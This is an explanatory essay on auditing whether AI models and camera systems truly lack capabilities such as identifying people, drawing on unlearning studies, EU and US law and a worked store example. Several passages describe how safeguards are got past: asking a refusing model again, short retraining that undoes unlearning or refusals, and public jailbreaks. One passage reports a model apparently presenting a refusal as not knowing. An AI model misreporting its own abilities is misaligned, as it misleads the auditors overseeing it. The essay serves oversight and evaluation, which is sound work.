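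A high refusal rate offers limited protection if a user can ask again. If a model refused 98% of requests at random, a user who asked 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) provides some evidence that refusals vary in this way. It tested requests to alter pictures of people, sending each one five times under identical conditions, and GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. An auditor should repeat each request and report how many requests ever got through, as well as the average refusal rate.

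A model's refusal rate also depends on the form of the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the same written requests with and without a blank image. The open model Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful requests without the image and 92.5% with it. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4.5% to 15.6%, which suggests that the image made the model more cautious in general and no better at recognising harm. A vendor's refusal rate is therefore good evidence only for requests like those the vendor tested.

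An average refusal rate can also hide weaker protection for some groups. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about pictures of Asian people but only 35.4% of those about pictures of Black people. Four of the six models hardly ever refused requests about any group. Because the GDPR's test covers every person, the auditor should look at the group with the lowest refusal rate.

Refusal and inability can look identical in a benchmark. *FaceXBench* (2025) showed GPT-4o a photograph of the actress Alison Brie and four possible names. The model replied that it didn't know who she was, and the benchmark scored this as a wrong answer. A guess would have had a one in four chance of being right, so the reply may have been a refusal worded as not knowing. *MultiPriv* (2025) has the opposite weakness when it counts refusals. It treats any attempt as "not refused", even if the answer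 is wrong, so a model could score zero for refusals without being able to identify anyone.

A model's explanation for a refusal doesn't settle whether it lacks the capability. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person was in a picture, even after it had been shown a labelled reference photograph. Its explanation attributed the answer to safety rules, not a lack of ability. That is plausible, but a language model can generate a convincing explanation without access to the real cause of its answer.

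Wrong names are better evidence of inability than refusals, because they show that the model attempted the task. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) asked the open model InternVL3.5 to name celebrities, using four photographs of each. The 14-billion-parameter version never recognised the footballer Lionel Messi, naming Cristiano Ronaldo, the actor Chris Hemsworth and others instead. But it named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time. Its maker could truthfully say that the model is bad at recognising faces, but not that it can't name people.

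These tests cover older or smaller models, and several included no requests for names, so they don't show how often a leading assistant would name a stranger today. An auditor with the maker's cooperation can test that directly by running the same photographs through a version without the refusal training.

### Removing knowledge and leaving it out

Makers can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, retrains the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. The knowledge often remains in the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) described the effect of such retraining as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that a little more training can restore.

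In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning material related to biological threats with leaving it out of training. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without that material. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a classifier then restored some harmless ones. The stricter filter, which used only keywords, removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

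The researchers tested the models with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They first discarded or reworked many of the questions, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would have been right 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects.

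O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of text they had missed. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking, so a customer who adapts a model for an innocent purpose may restore an ability the maker thought it had removed.

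The retraining took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, which many companies could afford. The result doesn't show what testers could achieve with a larger budget, so an auditor who relies on such a test should record how much effort they put in.

A more serious limit is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. For an assistant with web search, leaving material out of training may make little difference if the material is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such an assistant adds little, because its user could search directly. That reply is weaker for identification, where the facts are often public and most of the work is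 combining them.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a similar measure with a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, and the released model solved 81%. In the test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an AI agent received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choice. The programs included real software such as the Linux kernel.

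The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solves about four in five tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. The new model therefore gained about 48 percentage points without the removed material, compared with 57 with it, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably from general coding practice. Moonshot also made the cuts only in the later stages of training, so they did not remove anything the model had learned earlier.

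Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company didn't claim that the model can't hack. A model can be excellent at hacking and still meet Moonshot's standard, as long as a better one already exists. Comparing versions with and without the cuts shows what the cuts achieved, but an auditor should use the 81% figure to judge whether the model lacks the ability.

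The two cases suggest that makers can leave out facts more easily than skills, though the models differ too much in size and training for a firm conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out specialist knowledge that appears in a recognisable set of documents, whereas hacking draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming. The distinction matters for identifying people. A maker could fairly easily keep the names of celebrities out of a model's training data, but it would be much harder to train a model to compare pictures well without it also learning to tell whether two faces match.

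### Present and potential ability

American courts have had to decide how much modification a device can need and still count as having a capability. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones from autodialers, which it defines as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a device's capacity includes features that someone could add with software.

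Anyone can download a dialling app, so this reading made every smartphone an autodialer. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit rejected it as unreasonably broad in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*. The court gave the example of someone who gets a new acquaintance's number from a friend and texts an invitation to a party. Under the FCC's approach, the sender would have broken federal law and owed at least $500, even though she never used an autodialing feature.

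The companies that brought the case argued that only a device's "present ability" should count. The court didn't find that label decisive, because even a phone with an autodialing button has to change its state before it can autodial. It gave more weight to how much change a device needs, which could range from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment from top to bottom. It didn't say exactly how much change would mean that a device lacked the capacity. Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, took a stricter view later that year. According to ZwillGen's *Third Circuit Inflicts Blow to TCPA Lawsuits* (2018), it required actual, present capacity and excluded systems that need modification.

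The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) left open how much modification is too much. Facebook had sent login alerts to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, using a system that dialled stored numbers. The court decided, largely on grammar, that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers. It also shared the worry about covering ordinary devices. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* quotes its concern that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones".

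A later case offers the closest parallel to a safeguard. In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), the Third Circuit held that equipment can be an autodialer even if its owner never uses its ability to generate random numbers, but that a caller breaks the law only by using that feature, as Faegre Drinker's *ATDS Status Turns on Capability of Dialing Equipment, Not Actual Use* (2022) explains. Many companies own equipment that could do this but disable the feature to avoid liability, according to a commentary on JD Supra. Navient, a student loan company, won because it had called people from lists linked to borrowers' accounts. According to Midpage's summary, the court also counted Navient's dialler and a separate database server as one piece of equipment, much as an auditor would count the camera and the till together if the shop had connected them.

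The Third Circuit (2024) later repeated that such calls are excluded because dialling from a customer list doesn't threaten the harm that the law targets, such as randomly ringing emergency lines. But Navient's defence depended on a statute that forbids making calls *using* an autodialer. If a law forbade *selling* equipment with the capacity, a disabled feature would protect the seller much less.

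The GDPR's test of means "reasonably likely to be used" also depends on effort, but it includes means outside the device. Suppose the shop camera only stores pictures, and the manager could spend five minutes installing a program that matches the faces in them. Under the Third Circuit's 2018 reading of "capacity", the camera would lack the ability to match faces until she installed the program. Under the GDPR, the pictures may already be personal data, because the program is readily available to her.

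The GDPR also deals with changes that are easy but unlikely, because its test depends on how likely somebody is to use the means of identifying a person. The FCC's reading, by contrast, covered every smartphone because it counted any feature that somebody could readily add, even if few owners ever would.

### Whether a blocked ability is an absent one

The argument for treating a robust safeguard as equivalent to lacking the capability is that people are harmed by what a system actually does. If nobody who might misuse the camera can get past the block, customers are as safe as if the camera had never been able to recognise them. The CNIL reasons similarly when it accepts that an AI system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it isn't anonymous. Requiring removal could also destroy lawful uses. Moonshot kept general coding in its training, and most of the hacking ability remained.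 Removing that ability too might have ruined the model's ability to program.

Those who would accept only removal can object that a safeguard lets the maker decide whether the capability is available. The company can lift the block for a large customer, under government pressure or after a change of owner, and outsiders may never notice. Tests can also miss ways around the safeguard. These objections are strong when the rule aims to restrain the maker or its customers, but weaker when it aims to restrain strangers with no influence over the maker.

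However, a capability removed from a model can return. The maker usually still has the material and can train the model on it again, and a model that never learned something may read it in a search result. It makes more sense to judge both removal and safeguards by who can undo them and how difficult that would be. By this standard, a product can effectively lack a capability that the model inside it has, provided the safeguards hold against everyone the rule aims to restrain. The maker should have to show with tests that they do, since it knows the model has the capability.

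The wording of the rule may override this reasoning. The EU's new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent expressly takes adequate safeguards into account. A rule that forbids the sale of any model trained to recognise faces would apply regardless of safeguards.

### Hosted and openly released models

Whether a model counts as lacking a capability can depend on how its maker releases it. A hosted model runs on the maker's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the maker's filters and monitoring stay in place. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change its weights and run it without the maker's filters or instructions. The downloaded weights still include trained refusals, but a short retraining may remove them. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

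NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compares models on a benchmark of whether they can turn a known flaw into a working attack, using results from British and American government evaluators. TechInformed reports that the evaluators tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. That was a fair way to compare ability, but the results overstate what an ordinary user of the hosted models could obtain.

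Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the evaluation, and Moonshot has since released the weights. A less capable open model can therefore give the public more of a capability than a stronger hosted model with effective safeguards.

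Hosting also has weaknesses, because the maker can change the model or loosen a filter overnight and may give some customers more access than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without sensitive material and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that material. Such a product would have the capability for some accounts but not others, so an auditor would need to test each type of account. For an open model, the auditor should also test copies that somebody has retrained on a plausible budget or connected to a search engine.

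The shop camera could also come in either form. If the matching software runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor has disabled it, the manager can't easily turn it on. If the vendor sells her a box with the complete software inside, she can hire a technician to turn it on, so the word "disabled" in the manual is much weaker evidence that the camera lacks the capability.

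## Reaching and writing the verdict

Suppose a department store is about to buy cameras whose vendor says they "count visitors and identify no one". An auditor finds that the cameras film people from the ceiling, and the software blanks out every head and computes an embedding from the rest of the body. The software stores no names, but it keeps the embeddings for 30 days so that its report on "unique visitors" doesn't count anybody twice. A staff screen shows a number for each visitor as they come in, and clicking on the number opens that person's earlier visits.

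The auditor recruits 200 volunteers to visit the store and return within two weeks. About 10,000 people enter the store in that time. Half of the volunteers return in the same clothes, and the other half change everything, including their shoes and bags.

| Result | Same clothes | Different clothes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the right earlier visit | 92 | 38 | 130 |
| Linked to somebody else's visit | 3 | 11 | 14 |
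| No link | 5 | 51 | 56 |

The software linked 144 of the 200 volunteers, and 130 of those links were correct. Its precision was therefore 90% (130 of 144) and its recall 65% (130 of 200). A random choice among thousands of stored visitors would almost never be right, so luck can't explain the results in either column. Most of the ability depends on clothes, but the 38 correct links in the second column must come from something else, most likely build or posture, since the heads were blanked out.

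The 90% overstates the precision to expect among the store's actual visitors, because everyone in this test had visited before. The auditor therefore sends in 300 people who have never been to the store, and the software wrongly links three of them, or 1%, to a stranger's visit. The auditor estimates from a survey at the door that about 500 of the 10,000 visitors are returning. If the software performs the same on them as on the volunteers, it will link 325 correctly and 35 wrongly. It will also wrongly link 95 of the 9,500 newcomers. In total, 325 of 455 links will be correct, which is a precision of 71%.

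Even this figure is uncertain. With three errors in 300, the true error rate for newcomers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so precision could be anywhere from 86% down to 51%. Testing more newcomers would narrow the range more efficiently than testing more returning volunteers.

### Whether the links are good enough to act on

The EDPB asks whether a result is reliable enough in the circumstances for someone to tell people apart and treat them differently. A single percentage isn't enough to decide this, because the store could use the same links in different ways.

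Let g be what the store gains by acting on a correct link and c what it loses by acting on a wrong one. Acting pays on average if:

precision > c / (c + g)

If a voucher for a returning customer brings in €4 and a voucher for the wrong person wastes €1, the store should send vouchers at any precision above 20%, so 71% is ample. The store might also want a guard to stop people who were caught stealing last week. If stopping a thief saves €100 and stopping an innocent customer costs €1,000, the store needs a precision of about 91%, so 71% is too low.

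The law contains no such formula, but the arithmetic helps to predict whether anybody would act on the links. It has to count the downsides for the store, not for the customer. A manager might tell the guard to watch everyone the software picks out, even if three in ten are the wrong people, because watching them is little trouble for the store. Low precision is therefore a poor defence when the rule is meant to protect people from suspicion.

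The average can also understate the store's capability, because staff may be able to limit themselves to the links the software scores highest.

### Three rules, three verdicts

The auditor can now apply three rules to the same facts: a hypothetical city ban on analysing faces to recognise people, the GDPR's test, and the AI Act's definition of biometric identification.

| Rule | Facts that decide it | Verdict |
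|---|---|---|
| Ban on face recognition | The software blanks out heads before it computes anything | The cameras comply |
| GDPR | Staff can distinguish a returning visitor and treat her differently | The data are personal, and "identify no one" is false |
| AI Act's definition of biometric identification | The vendor sells the cameras for counting, but some links depend on the body | Probably not met as sold, and probably met if the vendor offered to recognise regulars |

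The first verdict is the most certain because the auditor can confirm it in the code and then repeat the test on recordings with the volunteers' faces swapped. If the links stay the same, the system does not use faces to make them.

Under the GDPR, the lack of names doesn't help the vendor. The staff screen already distinguishes returning visitors as they walk in, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate how somebody might identify them later. If the store started sending offers by visitor number, this would come close to what the EDPB calls a simple case, where a company clearly uses data to treat or influence a specific individual. The remaining doubt is legal, because the EDPB's guidelines are a draft and the Court of Justice hasn't settled whether distinguishing a nameless person is enough to count as identification. The verdict doesn't by itself make the cameras illegal.

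The third rule takes the most work, because the auditor has to check the features, the database and the purpose separately. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines biometric data as a type of personal data, so the auditor first has to determine whether the data is personal under the GDPR.

Clothes aren't biometric. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket. The 38 links that survived a change of clothes are harder to classify. Recital 15 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes body shape, gait and posture among the features used for biometric identification. But the Commission also says that a police tool that tracks a suspect by clothing colour and "body outline"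 isn't high-risk, provided that it doesn't extract or match biometric features. An embedding that picks out the same person in new clothes from thousands of others captures more about that person than a rough outline, which may be no more personal than a coat.

The store's database raises a similar question. The European Commission accepts that a reference database can belong to a private company and that identity isn't limited to civil identity. It describes matching an unknown suspect to an earlier biometric profile as a form of initial identification. But it excludes software that sorts the material from one crime scene, even if the software compares faces, because the dataset is closed and nobody's identity is established. The store's system is closer to the examples the Commission includes, because its collection grows every day and the software compares each arrival with people from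 earlier days.

The remaining criterion is purpose, which currently favours the vendor. The vendor's manual and brochure consistently describe counting, which includes avoiding double counting. If a sales deck promised to "recognise your regulars", the auditor would probably have to reverse the verdict. The system would then also be remote, because people who walk under a ceiling camera take no active part in their identification, even if there is a notice at the door. It would be high-risk, with extra duties from December 2027, but not banned.

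The three verdicts differ because the city's ban concerns an input, the GDPR concerns what somebody can do with the result, and the AI Act's definition combines a kind of data with a purpose. The vendor can truthfully advertise "no face recognition", but it can't use that verdict to support the much broader claim that its systems "identify no one".

### A scale of findings

A yes-or-no verdict on whether the system has the capability is too coarse. A function that runs all day calls for a different response from one that a technician could add in an afternoon, so the auditor should grade each result the system might produce.

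| Grade | Meaning | Example from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised in operation | Ordinary use already produces the result | The software links visits to avoid double counting |
| Available on request | A user can get the result with existing functions and permissions | Staff can open one person's earlier visits |
| Available after modest change | Somebody can get it with a new setting, connection or short retraining | A technician needs three hours to send an alert when a chosen visitor returns |
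| Not found at a stated level of effort | A serious attempt failed | A tester with 40 hours and the store's receipts couldn't name any of 300 volunteers |

A single product can have results in all four grades, as this one does. An overall grade would hide that the vendor is right about names but wrong about distinguishing people.

The report should state how many hours and how much money and skill a "modest" change would take, and who would make it. How much the third grade matters depends on the rule, as it did in the American autodialer cases. Under the GDPR, the alert counts if the store is reasonably likely to set it up, and three hours of a technician's time won't deter a store that wants to know when its best customers arrive.

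The scale has no grade for "impossible" because failed attempts can't establish impossibility, though an argument from the system's design sometimes can. If a door counter only registers when someone interrupts a beam of light, it receives no information that could distinguish one adult from another, and the auditor can say so without testing it on volunteers.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose the tester had tried to name only 20 volunteers and failed every time. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 20 straight failures would still be 82%. So the auditor should report the highest success rate that is still plausible after those failures.

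If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the true rate | Equivalent among 10,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 people |
| 59 | 5% | 500 people |
| 300 | 1% | 100 people |
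| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 people |

Some statisticians prefer a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious and gives 16% or 17% for 20 attempts, depending on the method.

These limits are valid only if the attempts are independent and the volunteers resemble the store's visitors. Twenty attempts on one volunteer are weak evidence about the other 9,999 people. The limits also apply only to the method the tester used. A test with 3,000 volunteers and an outdated tool gives a precise result that may no longer be relevant.

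Random sampling is also a poor way to find the few people who are easiest to identify. If one visitor in 5,000 is a local celebrity or uses an unusual wheelchair, a sample of 300 will probably miss them all. The GDPR's test covers every person in the data, so the auditor should also search deliberately for distinctive people and report those results separately.

Small tests are just as imprecise when the system succeeds. If it succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. That result is ample proof of an ability that chance can't explain, but a poor basis for quoting "80%" in a headline.

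### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle a point, the verdict depends on who had to prove it. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) argues in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* that EU data protection law places the burden of proof on the organisation that claims to have anonymised the data.

One of her examples is a 2023 decision by the French regulator about Doctissimo, a health website that said it had anonymised its users' quiz answers. Its contractor had replaced usernames with random strings and hashed the IP addresses, running each one through a formula that always gives the same output for the same address. Because the contractor hadn't used a secret key and the number of possible addresses is limited, Doctissimo could have hashed them all and looked for matches. The company had also left forum posts untouched, and these could contain identifying details. It wasn't enough for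 Doctissimo to argue that nobody had demonstrated a risk of re-identification.

A company can also produce documents and still fail to meet the burden. In the same year, the Italian regulator examined Thin, a company that collected patient records from family doctors through an add-on to their software. Thin said an independent firm checked the records and blocked any with a frequency below ten, and it submitted a report on re-identification tests. The regulator still found that Thin hadn't adequately dealt with the risk of singling out. Stalla-Bourdillon suggests that Thin's refusal to accept any responsibility for the anonymisation may partly explain the severity of the decision.

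Advocate General Spielmann took the opposite view in his opinion on the *SRB* case, writing that the European Data Protection Supervisor should have shown why replacing names with codes was insufficient. Stalla-Bourdillon, writing before the court's judgment, calls this problematic. Her position is more practical, since the company knows its own system and can test it. But no company can prove that nobody will ever identify anyone, so it is fair to ask the company to name the plausible intruders and show what happened when testers with the same means tried to identify people.

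An outside auditor is in a different position from a regulator. Anyone who accuses a vendor of identifying people needs evidence that it does, and the EDPB doesn't accept theoretical possibilities alone as proof from third parties. In the American case about Facebook's face signatures, Zellmer lost partly because he hadn't tested them. An auditor should therefore allow for three outcomes: the evidence supports the disclaimer, refutes it or leaves it unverified. If the disclaimer is unverified, the vendor may lose before a data protection regulator, but the claimant may lose in a lawsuit.

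Under the AI Act, providers first classify their own systems, and national authorities supervise them. A provider that thinks its system is exempt from the high-risk category must record its reasons before selling it. The European Commission notes that authorities can review the classification, demand corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The auditor should ask for this record, since it commits the provider to a description of what the system does. One common exemption, for narrow procedural tasks, doesn't cover systems that profile people, for instance by evaluating their preferences or movements.

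Official standards give auditors little guidance so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, says that by October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. An auditor who needs a pass mark for precision will have to choose one and justify it.

### When the vendor limits access

Limited access weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. If an auditor with an ordinary staff account can open records of a customer's earlier visits, that finding holds regardless of what else is on the vendor's servers. But if the auditor finds no names through that account, the system might still store names in a database that only the vendor's engineers can see.

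Suppose the vendor of the store's cameras refuses access to its servers. The auditor then can't confirm the vendor's statement that it deletes embeddings after 30 days, and should mark it as unverified. The refusal doesn't prove that the vendor keeps the embeddings, since it may have other reasons, such as protecting other customers' data. But accepting the statement would reward the refusal. A test can sometimes partly replace the missing access. For example, the auditor could send volunteers back to the store after 40 days. If the software still links them to their earlier visits, the vendor hasn't deleted their embeddings. If it doesn't, the vendor may have deleted the embeddings or merely stopped searching them.

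The vendor may also try to control what the auditor tests. A demonstration unit can have a stricter threshold than the units on sale, and engineers who know the test dates can change the settings. The auditor can reduce this risk by buying a unit through an ordinary customer, or by comparing the test unit's software version and configuration with those of a unit already in use. If the vendor submits only the counting module and sells the matching module separately, the auditor should test both together. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the Commission's draft as taking the same approach to components whose combined output materially influences a decision.

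### Does this test convict every general-purpose model?

A general-purpose assistant can compare photographs, search the web and write matching software. If an auditor counts everything a product could do with the right prompt, the assistant has almost every capability a law might forbid, and so does a laptop. Because everything would fail this test, it would be useless and would let auditors accuse whichever company they liked. Critics have long complained that the GDPR's broad idea of identifiability similarly threatens to make it "the law of everything".

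One reply is that the verdict depends on more than capability. A rule must also forbid the result, and someone must have access to the necessary material and a means they are reasonably likely to use. These conditions narrow the test considerably, though some do so better than others.

The verdict often depends mostly on what the rule covers. The AI Act restricts how police use real-time remote biometric identification, so a company doesn't break that ban by selling an assistant that could compare faces. But a rule can also cover more systems, as the European Commission's draft does by including those whose providers present them as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses, though the consequence is a set of duties, not a prohibition.

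A product may have a capability that its model lacks, because of the data the product can access. On its own, the assistant has no information about the store's visitors. If the store connects it to a month of footage, the combined system may recognise them, and the finding applies to that system. The European Commission points out that a customer may also take on the provider's obligations by changing the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk.

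The third condition is getting weaker as identification gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' agent found two-thirds of its targets on a technology forum for a few dollars each, so an auditor can't dismiss such a method as unlikely. The finding that an assistant with web search can re-identify people who write openly about their lives is correct. Under the GDPR, this will make it harder for companies holding pseudonymous posts or interviews to call them anonymous, but it doesn't make the assistant illegal.

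The EU's new ban on non-consensual intimate images is a harder test of the reply, because it can apply to a general-purpose image generator whose maker never intended it to produce them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Because of the condition about safeguards, the ban doesn't apply to every image generator. During the drafting, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take suitable precautions shouldn't be liable for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards, and that open-source developers might need further protection. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the safeguards have to take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account. A jailbreak that users share on a public forum would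 therefore probably count against the provider, while one that takes an expert several weeks might not.

The reply succeeds when a rule depends on purpose, use, likelihood or safeguards, but fails when a law forbids the ability itself and sets no threshold. The American regulator read "capacity" this way, so every smartphone counted as an autodialer. An auditor applying such a law should run the same test on a few ordinary products and publish the results. If those products all fail, readers can see that the problem lies in the law.

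### Wording the finding

A finding should let another auditor repeat the test and let the vendor dispute a particular step. For the store's cameras, it might read:

> In November 2026 the auditor tested version 4.1 of the software in one store, with the vendor's standard settings. The software links a person's visits in ordinary operation. Of 200 volunteers who returned within 14 days, it linked 130 correctly and 14 wrongly, and gave no link for 56. It wrongly linked 3 of 300 newcomers. If 5% of visitors are returning, about 71% of its links will be correct, though uncertainty in the error rate for newcomers means the share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 86%. Staff can open a returning visitor's history on request and treat that person differently. The statement that the cameras "identify no one" is therefore false under the definition in the EDPB's draft guidelines of 7 July 2026.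 The software does not analyse faces. A tester with a staff account, the store's receipts and web search spent 40 hours trying to name 300 volunteers and named none, but the true share who could be named this way could still be as high as 1%. The vendor refused access to its servers, so the auditor could not verify that it deletes embeddings after 30 days.

The wording leaves out "cannot identify" and "is anonymous" because the evidence supports neither. It also states the definition under which the disclaimer is false, so a reader who thinks identification requires a name can see that the disagreement is about the definition.

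Auditors who wrongly clear a system have often answered an easier question than whether it has the prohibited capability. In the store, they might find no faces or names and conclude that the cameras identify no one. They might test the product only in its default settings, or take 20 failed attempts as proof that it lacks the capability. A subtler mistake is to rely on the average, because software with a recall of 65% can still link a very tall customer every time.

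Auditors who wrongly condemn a system tend to exaggerate a real result. They might quote the 90% precision and leave out the newcomers, or treat each link as if it came with a name. Some use a database only the police could get and then describe the result as something a shop assistant could do. Others apply a verdict reached under one rule to a different rule, for instance by reporting that the store breaks a ban on face recognition because its data are personal under the GDPR.

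### When to test again

The report should give its finding an expiry date and list the events that would end it sooner. The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" is too narrow for this purpose. According to the European Commission's copy of the definitions, it covers only changes that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. A planned update or a looser threshold might not qualify, although either could change every number in the report.

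Keeping data for longer can also make links much less reliable. Suppose the store keeps data for a year instead of 30 days, and the software compares each newcomer with about twelve times as many people. If the chance of a false link grows accordingly, it will rise from 1% to about 11%. With nothing else changed, the software would wrongly link more than 1,000 newcomers a fortnight, and precision would fall from 71% to about 23%.

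Changes outside the product also matter. The EDPB advises leaving a safety margin for what intruders may be able to do later. A security breach can require a new assessment if the earlier one relied on some information staying secret. The auditor should add changes in the law to the list, including the final version of the EDPB's guidelines.

The failure to find names will be the first result to go out of date, because better AI agents might find them. If the volunteers agree, the auditor can keep the test material and repeat the search with little extra work whenever such agents appear. If the store introduces a loyalty card, the auditor has to start again, because the till could then supply the missing names.
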